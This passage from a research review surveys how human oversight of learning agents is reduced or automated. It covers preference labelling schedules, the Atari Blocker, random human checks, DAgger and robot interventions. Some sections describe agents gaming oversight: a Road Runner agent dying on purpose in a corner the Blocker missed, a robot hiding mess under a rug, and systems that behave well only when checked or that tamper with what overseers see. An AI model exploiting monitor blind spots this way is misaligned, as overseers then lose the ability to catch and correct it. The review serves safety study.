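People may find the last comparison harder than the first, unlike a simulated teacher. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had crowds of 50 people compare each pair of clips while a simulated walker learned to stand, walk or run. They collected 100 usable comparisons in each of ten evenly spread rounds, the last at step 190,000. Training continued until step 500,000, so the reward model was frozen for the last 62% of the run.

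The scores below are fractions of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Human labels, up to step 190,000 | Synthetic labels, same period | Human labels, after step 190,000 | Synthetic labels, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

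While labels were still arriving, the two kinds of policy did about equally well. After the last round, the policies trained on human labels fell behind, by a wide margin on the standing task. The end of labelling alone cannot explain this, because both groups stopped receiving labels at the same step. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to choose between two clips when both are close to the desired behaviour. They say the resulting reward models generalised less well to the nearly correct behaviour that the policies produced later.

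Results from the first round fit this explanation. All the policies began with the same clips of unstructured movement, and after 20,000 steps of training on that round's labels, human feedback led to better policies than synthetic feedback on every task. For walking, the scores were 0.87 with human feedback and 0.69 with synthetic feedback. People seem to be good at spotting a promising attempt among many bad ones.

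Other evidence fits less well with the idea that late comparisons confused people. If they had, people's choices should have matched the synthetic labels less and less. This happened for walking in the last two rounds, but for standing and running the match improved slightly, and standing had the largest gap in performance. The scores also use the same formula that produced the synthetic labels. One policy that the crowd trained to walk ran instead, lifting both feet off the ground, which people may have liked even though it scored worse under the formula.

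If people do become less reliable as the policy improves, a developer could reasonably ask them fewer questions late in training. But the policy still needs guidance then, as the Pong rallies showed, so it might be better to make the questions easier by using longer clips or clearer instructions. Metcalf and colleagues kept the same schedule throughout and did not test either option.

### Newer methods

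*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) presents R4, a method that gathers feedback less often as training proceeds. The paper tested R4 without this falling schedule, without its special way of choosing clips, and without both. In two of three tasks, R4 performed about as well without either feature. Having one of the two was enough to sustain performance, and having both brought small but consistent improvements.

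When the researchers gave R4's falling schedule to four rival algorithms that normally use an even one, including PEBBLE, their performance stayed about the same or got worse. The best schedule therefore seems to depend on the algorithm. The study's eight human participants rated a fixed collection of clips, so none of them worked under the falling schedule.

Much of the other work concerns which clips to show people. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) favours clips close to the current policy's behaviour, which addresses distribution shift without requiring more labels. Its method outperformed PEBBLE at several feedback frequencies and across a range of budgets, from as few as 60 comparisons on the walker. The experiments varied how often people were asked for comparisons, but did not test whether that rate should fall during training.

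Two papers from 2025 continue in this direction. *SENIOR* separately tests its methods for selecting clips and guiding exploration, and reports that making 10% of the labels wrong seriously harmed learning. *PB$^2$* chooses baselines that represent different ways of selecting clips. It uses budgets of only 4 to 20 comparisons on its navigation tasks, and a total of four leaves little room to lower the rate during training.

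A developer could also use the reward model's uncertainty to choose when to request comparisons. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) proposes algorithms that request a comparison only when their prediction of which behaviour a person would prefer is very uncertain. Labelling then slows as the reward model learns and can increase again if the policy reaches unfamiliar situations. The paper proves guarantees for problems with a simple linear structure, where the algorithm can calculate its uncertainty reliably.

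Neural networks come with no such assurance. Christiano and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among three reward models and used it to choose clips, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that the method had no benefit on Atari, while Lee and colleagues found that it helped the four-legged robot. Using the same measure to decide when to stop asking would be riskier. If all three reward models score the same exploit too highly, their scores will show little disagreement, and the system will not request the comparison that could expose the exploit.

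## Replacing a human overseer with a trained imitator

A contractor can compare two clips hours after the agent produced them, but someone has to stop a dangerous action before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to automate this job in Atari games. A person watched the agent and blocked its catastrophic actions for about 4.5 hours, and a classifier learned to imitate the blocks. The classifier then replaced the person, who no longer provided new labels and could no longer intervene.

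An agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent, even at the start of training, mistakes that the overseer would never accept. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it is learning, but it must not hit a pedestrian.

### The handover

At each step, the agent proposes an action. If the person thinks the action is safe, the agent takes it. If not, the person substitutes a safe action, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. The system records each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.

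The game then pauses while a neural network called the Blocker trains on these records. The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A very low threshold blocks nearly all dangerous actions but also many safe ones, so the researchers could start low and raise it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game. The person leaves when the Blocker does well on records it did not train on. The Blocker then oversees the agent for the rest of training, which took another 12 to 24 hours in these experiments.

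Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the researchers chose some outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer can prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Two of the researchers served as overseers, with the game slowed down for them.

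In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a catastrophe, while agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### A death that the Blocker missed

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level. Reinforcement learning agents tend to discover this exploit and die on purpose.

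An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual trick, but the agent had found another version. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker did not detect the danger.

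In trying to score points, the agent had begun to seek out the Blocker's mistakes. The game score could not reveal this problem, because dying in the corner raised the score.

To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent just 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames it had trained on, then trained it again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. With no oversight it was 0.005, so the repaired Blocker prevented about 98% of deaths. But at that rate, 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths.

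To find the wrong labels, the researchers reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the person. This helps because an imitator that has learned the general pattern will often disagree with a careless label. The corrections added no frames showing the new way to die, so careless labels must have caused much of the failure. Distribution shift probably explains the rest, since the agent's behaviour after 16 million frames was very different from what the overseer had watched in the first 4.5 hours.

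### Attempts that continue after training

In Pong, removing the Blocker as well as the human would have failed even after the agent had mastered the game, because the agent still attempted a forbidden move about once every hundred episodes. Saunders and colleagues tested whether this happened because the agent chooses its actions partly at random or because continued training makes it forget what it must not do.

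| How the agent chose its actions | Was it still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| Partly at random | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but stopping the learning did. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that stays out of the forbidden zone receives no more penalties for entering it, so it gradually forgets to avoid the zone and tries to enter again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

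Agents that received penalties but no blocks had the same problem. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the best total reward the agent could earn, so entering the zone was never worth it, but the catastrophe rate still levelled off above zero. Good behaviour is therefore a poor reason to remove an overseer while the policy is still training, though the last row of the table gives some support for removing it once training has stopped.

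### What the overseer's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of example catastrophes the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds of human time, or about 4.4 hours.

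The total was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had behaved this well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

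An overseer collects examples of danger fastest while the agent still performs badly, but the Blocker has to work on the agent's later behavior. Although a more competent agent is safer to oversee, each example of danger takes much more human time to collect. An algorithm that learns faster can increase the total human time, because catastrophes become rare before the Blocker has seen enough of them.

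Some dangers also appear only late in training. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Even at about 0.1 seconds per frame, the fastest a person can judge them, watching would take 10 million seconds, or nearly 350 eight-hour days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to such games, let alone to richer environments.

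They suggest several ways to reduce the human time required. The Blocker could learn from fewer examples, perhaps if the person explained why an action is dangerous. The person could take breaks while the agent is far from danger. Or the agent could deliberately look for catastrophes, ideally in a simulation, which would lower ρ. If every second observation were a catastrophe, collecting 120 catastrophes would take just over three minutes.

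### Held-out accuracy as a reason to leave

The Blocker's performance on held-out data determined when it replaced the person. The more catastrophes the data contain, the stronger this evidence is. If the Blocker misses a fraction p of catastrophes, the chance that it catches all of n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the Blocker catches all of 120 held-out catastrophes, a developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 2.5% of catastrophes.

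That is generous to the Pong experiment, which had only 120 labelled catastrophes in total. If a fifth of them were held out, the test would contain 24, and the limit would be about 12%. Neighbouring frames in a game are nearly identical, so those 24 may represent only a few separate incidents. And if the developer lowers the threshold until the Blocker catches every held-out catastrophe, those examples can no longer be used to test it.

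Whether 2.5% is good enough depends on how often the agent tries something dangerous. At the Pong agent's later rate of one attempt per 100,000 frames, a run of 100 million frames contains about 1,000 attempts, and a 2.5% miss rate would let 25 through. To expect fewer than one miss, the developer needs a miss rate below 0.1%, and confirming that rate takes about 3,000 held-out catastrophes without an error. A person would have to watch for about 110 hours to collect them at the early ρ of 166, and for more than seven years at the later ρ of 100,000.

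All of this applies only to situations like those in the sample. The rule of three can't bound the Blocker's error rate at the top of the screen in Road Runner if the agent never went there while the overseer was watching. Held-out data also contain the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer let a dangerous action through, a Blocker that does the same is counted as correct.

A later test shows how much held-out results can differ from training results. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used a small grid world called Island Navigation, in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a trained Blocker took over. Prakash and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with one that first learned a model of its environment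 and used that model to plan.

With the ordinary agent, the Blocker caught 96% of dangerous moves in the held-out data, but catastrophes during training fell only from 188 to 157. With the planning agent, it caught 100%, but there were still 22 catastrophes, compared with 100 without a Blocker. The held-out share caught for the planning agent was 100% after 500 steps of human data, 92% after 750 and 100% after 1,000, which suggests that the test set was too small to distinguish these Blockers. Collecting 2,000 steps raised overall accuracy to 100%, but the researchers deliberately used the weaker version so that differences between the methods would show.

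People may also disagree about what the classifier should have caught. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) trained classifiers to detect story continuations in which someone is injured. The classifiers did well on held-out text of the kinds they had trained on, which did not surprise the researchers. One of the few misses concerned a character who "didn't look so good" the last time another character saw him. The researchers thought he was probably injured or ill, but he could also have been drunk.

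### Why the pattern of misses matters

An average miss rate does not show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies RIFT, an algorithm that learns from a penalty of −1 whenever an overseer intervenes. If the overseer misses a fraction q of the cases that deserve intervention, the average penalty in those cases shrinks to −(1 − q). If a fifth are missed at random, the average is −0.8, and the agent still learns to avoid the behaviour. In experiments with a simulated lunar lander, RIFT coped well with random misses.

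In Road Runner, the misses were concentrated in one corner of the screen. The miss probability q was close to 1 there, so the penalty almost disappeared while the extra points remained. The agent would have learned to go to that corner even if the overall miss rate had been tiny.

In the lunar lander experiments, an intervention ends the episode, so a false alarm deprives the agent of whatever it would have learned from the remaining steps. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would end about 63% of episodes before they reached 1,000 steps. This limits how far a developer can lower the Blocker's threshold for extra safety.

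### Rewards on a few episodes

The Blocker's human overseer left completely, but other proposals train a stand-in for the person and keep some human checks. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is still evaluated on all of them. The agent either sees the reward on randomly chosen episodes (the random version) or requests it where it would be most useful (the active version).

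The simplest approach is to ignore the episodes without a reward. If 10% of episodes are labelled, collecting the same number of rewards this way takes about ten times as many episodes. A better algorithm would also use the other 90%, for example by training a model to predict their rewards, and might learn almost as fast as if a person had judged every episode. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with tasks such as balancing a pole, with rewards on a random 10% of episodes, and then moving on to Atari. Christiano and colleagues built one form of this idea a year later with their reward model.

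The proposal also covers easily obtained substitutes for human judgement. Suppose the real reward for a cleaning robot is a person's detailed inspection of the room. The robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and later that checking for visible dirt takes less effort and is nearly as accurate. If it then hides the mess under a rug, no dirt is visible but the inspection goes badly, so the robot learns that visible dirt is no longer a reliable guide. This works only if the inspections continue and the inspector looks under the rug.

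*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to robots that keep learning after deployment. Their reward can depend on things that are hard to measure, such as the positions of objects or the user's emotional state, so they have to do without it in many situations.

### Random human checks

Paul Christiano, who worked on several of these methods, took the random version further in a series of blog posts. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, published on Arbital, a system consults a person about each decision with a small probability, such as 0.001%. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. A thousand machines that each make a thousand decisions a day would need a person for about ten decisions a day. That person could spend an hour on each, even if the machines had to act in seconds.

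Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce the probability of consulting people to zero. People who are never consulted forget what they are supposed to do, and the predictor needs examples of their judgements. The second reason weakens as the predictor improves, because a capable system can infer a lot from other evidence. For example, if someone has said "please be careful with those boxes", the system can infer that they would probably object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes.

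A further post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the decisions for human review should be chosen at random. If an unpredictable draw after each decision determines whether a person reviews it, the reviewed decisions are a fair sample of all decisions, including the agent's newest behaviour. In Christiano's view, a system that behaves well on the reviewed decisions must therefore behave well on the others. A Blocker's held-out data are not a fair sample, because they come from an earlier policy.

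This holds for failures common enough to appear in the sample. If a person checks 1% of episodes and the system fails in 0.1%, the chance that an episode is both a failure and checked is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. By the rule of three, the person has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure after about 300,000 episodes, by which time about 300 failures will have happened.

| Share of episodes checked | Episodes needed | Human checks | Failures in that time |
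|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.001% | 300 million | 3,000 | 300,000 |

The number of human checks is the same in every row because it depends only on how rare the failure is. A lower check rate saves labour per episode, but finding a given failure still takes the same number of checks, and more failures happen before one is found.

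Random checks could still have helped in Road Runner. Checking one frame in a thousand over 16 million frames would have taken about 3.6 hours at 0.8 seconds each, slightly less time than the original oversight took. With one death per 500 frames, as in the run with the faulty Blocker, these checks would have had a 95% chance of catching a death within 1.5 million frames. The agent would have died about 3,000 times by then, which is acceptable in a video game but would not be for a car on a real road.

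A developer could find failures sooner by choosing which cases to check. Christiano's *Efficient feedback* recommends active learning, which directs human attention to the most informative cases instead of a random subset. But the chosen cases aren't a representative sample, so a sensible compromise would be to pick a small share of the cases at random and use those to estimate the overall failure rate.

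### Objections to a predicted overseer

One objection to Christiano's proposal is that the system might behave well only when it predicts a check. If checks always happened on weekday mornings, for example, training could produce a policy that behaves well only then. The proposal avoids this by choosing at random whether to check each decision, after the system has made it. This works only if nothing else reveals the check, such as a difference in the inputs the system receives.

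The predictor may also be wrong. Christiano accepts this but argues that even a weak predictor aims at what the person would want, though it may misjudge it, and has no separate goal. This is less reassuring when a policy trains against the predictor, since the Road Runner agent needed only one misjudgement by the Blocker to exploit. Christiano also suggests a test. People record the circumstances of some decisions, think about them at length, and then compare their conclusions with the machine's predictions and with a person's quick judgement. If the machine's predictions are closer to the considered conclusions, replacing the hurried person loses little in that setting.

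A more serious worry is that a capable system might bypass the person by interfering with what they see or how they reply. Christiano answers that every form of oversight has this weakness and that the predictor adds only one more point of failure. He argues that the best solution is a system with no motive to interfere. Random checks cannot show whether a system has this motive if it can also control what the checks reveal.

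### A human predictor that keeps learning

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a system in which the imitator keeps receiving new examples from the overseer. Their method, iterated amplification, is for questions too hard for a person to answer or judge directly. The person splits a question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step. It can now answer slightly harder questions, so the person can use it to answer even harder ones.

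For instance, a person comparing two designs for a transit system might ask the model which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The person decides how to weigh the answers, so human values enter through that weighing.

Having a person do this for every training question would take far too long, so a second model, the human predictor, learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. Four processes run at the same time:

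1. The person answers some questions with the model's help, and the system records each decision.
2. The human predictor trains on these records.
3. The human predictor takes the person's place and produces many more answers with the model's help.
4. The model trains on those answers.

The first process continues throughout training because the person's job changes. At first the model answers at random, so the person learns nothing from it and can handle only simple questions. Later the answers are useful and the person has to combine them. A predictor trained only on the early records would have no examples of this later work, just as the Road Runner Blocker had no examples of the agent's later behaviour.

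The experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network or repeatedly applying a rearrangement of 64 items. The system needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions from the overseer per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. At one minute per decision, a person would need 100 to 400 hours per task.

No person took part, however. A short program did the splitting and combining, and it never got tired or contradicted itself. The paper acknowledges that the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, and expects realistic tasks to need many more examples. It also did not compare continued updates with a predictor that stopped learning early, so the case for continuing rests on the argument about changing answers. (Developers who let language models train on their own judgements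 face a similar choice when they decide whether to keep a few anchor labels.)

### Failures that must not happen once

Random checks find a failure only after it has happened, so they suit mistakes that a developer can tolerate a few times. Christiano discusses such mistakes in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. His post *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) deals with events so bad that they must not happen even once.

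His proposal has a person judge catastrophes in simulation, before they can happen in the real environment. An adversary, another trained model, generates situations in which the agent might cause a catastrophe. A judge examines the simulated result, and any catastrophe is added to the agent's training data with a reward of −1. The agent enters the real environment only after the adversary has failed to produce a catastrophe a set number of times in a row. The person can therefore label thousands of catastrophes without anyone getting hurt and without waiting for the agent to cause them by chance.

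*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) supports the general approach, arguing that standard testing is a very inefficient way to find rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. Its experiments with adversarial testing gave good results. But the method depends on how good the adversary is. If the adversary never thinks of the top of the screen, neither the agent nor the Blocker will learn about it. Christiano says the approach has serious problems and does not expect it to work alone. He also notes that a person may not recognise a catastrophic action by a powerful system even when shown it, and would give the job of recognising such actions to people working with AI.

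The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has looked for a way to estimate risks too rare to appear in any sample. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes that developers can use a detector for catastrophic actions during training, but that running it on every output afterwards would cost too much. They would then have to estimate how often the trained model would set it off. That estimate depends on the detector recognising catastrophes that nobody has seen yet.

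### Calling the person back

If some situations appear only late in training, the person could leave and return when those situations arise. *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) says the method requires either that the person watch the whole time or that something detect new situations and call the person back. *Trial without Error* had already set a strict standard for such a detector, which may call the person unnecessarily but must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

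Recent detectors for language models do not meet that standard. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones and raises an alarm when the distribution changes. It detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 steps on average. With mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. The test measured changes in the scores rather than in the classifier's accuracy, so the monitor may miss a classifier that confidently misjudges a few new inputs.

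*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses such a signal to decide when to request human labels. The system estimates, without new labels, how likely a safety classifier's decisions are to be correct. When the estimates suggest that conditions have changed, it first tries to repair the layer that makes the estimates, and retrains the classifier only if the repair fails within a fixed number of labels. It detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each involving a type of harm absent from its training data, and most episodes of drift needed no retraining. This schedule is more flexible than withdrawing the human after 4.5 hours, because human labeling can resume when conditions change.

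Automated overseers still struggle with timing. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor to stop a language-model agent just before it does irreversible harm. Training the monitor on its own false alarms raised the share of interventions at exactly the harmful step from 26.9% to 29.7%, and cut the share that came too early from 22.8% to 19.5%. Robot operators also have to choose the right moment to take over, and a robot can do physical damage before anyone reacts.

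## Robot operators who intervene less over training

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an early method for sharing control between an expert and a learner. At every step, the method chooses at random which of them acts, and the probability of choosing the expert falls from one round of training to the next.

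DAgger addresses a weakness of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. A mistake can put the policy in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to copy and makes more mistakes. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert did face, it can average as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

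### A falling share of control

In round i, DAgger chooses actions with the mixture

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

In round i, the expert π* acts with probability β_i, and the current policy π̂_i acts otherwise. The expert usually has full control in the first round (β_1 = 1). After that, β_i can decay exponentially, as p^(i−1), or drop straight to zero. Each round ends by training a new policy on the expert's labels from all rounds so far.

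The method's mathematical guarantee requires the average of these shares to approach zero as the number of rounds, N, grows:

(β_1 + β_2 + … + β_N) / N → 0

The finished policy will act alone, and even occasional help from an expert changes which situations it encounters. If the expert takes 1% of the steps, only 37% of 100-step episodes run without any help.

Ross and colleagues compared schedules on the video game Super Mario Bros. over 20 rounds, measuring how far Mario travelled through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. With p = 0.5, the expert's share averaged 10% across the rounds, and Mario travelled 3,030 units. When the expert's share dropped to zero after the first round, he travelled 2,980 units. With p = 0.9, the expert's share averaged 44%, and the policy learned more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended. A little help may have been useful because early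 policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, producing many nearly identical examples.

DAgger withdraws only the expert's control. The expert still labels every situation the system visits, so lowering β, the expert's share of control, does not reduce the labelling. In the Mario experiment, the labelling took no human effort because the expert was a planning program.

### Steering a car that does not respond

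Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people may also give worse labels when they are not in control. A driver normally turns the wheel, feels the car respond and adjusts. When β is zero, turning the wheel has no effect. At higher values it works at only some steps, which feels like a delay in the steering and can make the driver overcorrect.

Their test task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started with a policy trained on 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. For DAgger, β started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after every round, reaching 0.44 in the fifth. In simulation, DAgger's policy became unstable in the later rounds, as the driver's share of control fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels had deteriorated, though they did not measure label quality separately.

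In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the expert driver decides when to take control, instead of a formula setting the expert's share of it. The driver watches, takes over by turning the wheel when the car gets into danger, and hands control back by pressing a button. The system records labels only while the driver is in control. In the last round, the driver supplied fewer labels than in earlier rounds because the policy stayed out of danger.

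On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small for firm conclusions. They also say the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

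### Learning from corrections by trial and error

HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, also lets the operator decide when to take over. HG-DAgger copies the operator's corrections, whereas HIL-SERL uses them as experience for reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the following procedure:

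1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and earns a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.
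4. The system stores the policy's own steps in a second buffer and the operator's corrections in both. Every training batch draws half its examples from each buffer.

Drawing half of every batch from the demonstration buffer gives human data extra influence. If that buffer holds 5,000 steps and the other holds 45,000, training draws each demonstration step nine times as often as each step in the other buffer. The demonstration buffer still supplies half of every batch after the operator stops intervening, so old corrections continue to shape the policy.

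The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues recommend correcting specific mistakes and otherwise letting the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training. Such takeovers cause the algorithm to overestimate how well the robot will do from earlier situations, which can make training unstable.

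The table shows results for five of the tasks. The HG-DAgger policies had the same number of practice episodes and a comparable number of interventions.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 100% | 95% |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 | 100% | 79% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 100% | 41% |
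| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 100% | 29% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 100% | 2% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test on every task, and every task except the timing belt took at most 2.5 hours of training. Its attempts took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Most tasks had 100 test attempts. By the rule of three, 100 successes in a row give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, which might still be too high for a factory.

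Live corrections mattered more for some tasks than for others. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the system still flipped an object in a pan every time, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of attempts and never assembled the dashboard.

Luo and colleagues also tracked the intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a human takes control from the policy. It fell to zero with HIL-SERL, as takeovers became rarer and shorter, but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. The success rate recorded during HG-DAgger's training was probably too high, because it included episodes that the operator had rescued.

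### Software that takes over from the operator

Three systems from 2026 automate some or all of the takeovers. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to estimate the robot's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. A low value alone does not trigger help, because robots often pass through awkward positions on the way to success. The system looks at recent progress instead:

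R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ 0.9^i × (0.005 − ΔV_(t−i)), summed over i = 0 to 7

Here ΔV is the change in estimated progress, V, from one step to the next, and 0.005 is the expected change. If V has stayed at 0.5 for eight steps, R is about 0.014. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step and is now 0.5, R is about −0.014. Help starts when the predicted R reaches zero. The system then finds a similar moment in a recorded past episode, picks a more promising position that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it. A person can still take over in unsafe or unfamiliar situations.

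Across five tasks, UniIntervene succeeded in 88% of tests and HIL-SERL in 81%. The human controlled 14.6% of training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL. Each method had only 20 tests per task, so the difference in success could be due to chance, but human control fell on all five tasks. Deng and colleagues note that a poor progress estimate can trigger help too early or too late, and that recovery is less reliable for failures missing from the memory.

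AutoSERL, which Liu et al. built to remove the operator, takes its triggers for intervening from a single demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path and the nearest point on it lies ahead, the software moves the robot back to the path. If the robot makes less than 5 millimetres of progress in 20 steps near the object, the software moves it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration.

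AutoSERL also has an explicit rule for withdrawing help. The software stops intervening for the rest of training after one successful episode with fewer than ten interventions. When Liu et al. left the help on while training a robot to open a drawer, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined. They attribute the decline partly to over-reliance on the corrections. A threshold of 50 interventions worked less well than a threshold of ten, apparently because the help ended too soon.

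Without help, AutoSERL's policies succeeded in all 50 tests on each of six tasks. During training, a person still judged success and assigned the rewards by hand. The stopping rule applied only when the robot and objects started in the same positions every time, and under those conditions one good episode is weak evidence of general competence.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) replaces fixed triggers with a scheduler that learns during training. The scheduler chooses between leaving the policy in control, steering the robot towards a demonstrated path, and running a program of task-specific movements. It receives the task's reward minus a penalty for using help. Because the scheduler could still choose reliable help too often over the policy, the system regularly reserves a period in which the policy must act without automated help. The policy passes if it makes enough progress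 along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, and dangerous or badly off-course behaviour shortens it.

On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success without help rose from zero to 88%. Across five tasks, average success was 89.67%, and people controlled 0.77% of training steps, mostly to prevent accidents early on. But automated and human help together took up 56% of the steps, so the main saving was in human labour. The experiments did not test how much the unassisted periods contributed.

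Lin and colleagues also ran AutoSERL on their tasks and found that people had to control 14.29% of the steps. In one case, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot continued without the ring.

None of these rates includes the time people spend watching. On the ring task, people controlled 0.30% of the steps, or less than half a minute of a 131-minute run. But if a person has to be ready to prevent an accident at any point, they still have to watch for the full 131 minutes.

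### What can lower the intervention rate

The intervention rate depends on the operator and the test conditions as well as the robot's competence. It is roughly the number of errors per step, multiplied by the share of errors the operator acts on and the average length of a takeover. The table uses made-up numbers to show four ways the rate could halve.

| What changes | Errors per 1,000 steps | Share the operator acts on | Steps per takeover | Intervention rate |
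|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 90% | 50 | 18% |
| The policy improves | 2 | 90% | 50 | 9% |
| The robot gets easier cases | 2 | 90% | 50 | 9% |
| The operator tires and misses errors | 4 | 45% | 50 | 9% |
| The operator grows confident and hands back control sooner | 4 | 90% | 25 | 9% |

Only the first of these changes would justify withdrawing the operator. Tiredness is especially misleading because the rate falls just as supervision gets worse.

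Experiments with HIL-SERL show that the intervention rate can track competence only loosely. On a whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL reached 85% success in tests by both Deng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, but the operator controlled 30.5% of training steps in Deng and colleagues' tests and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two groups shared several members and used the same type of robot arm, though other differences between the set-ups may explain the gap.

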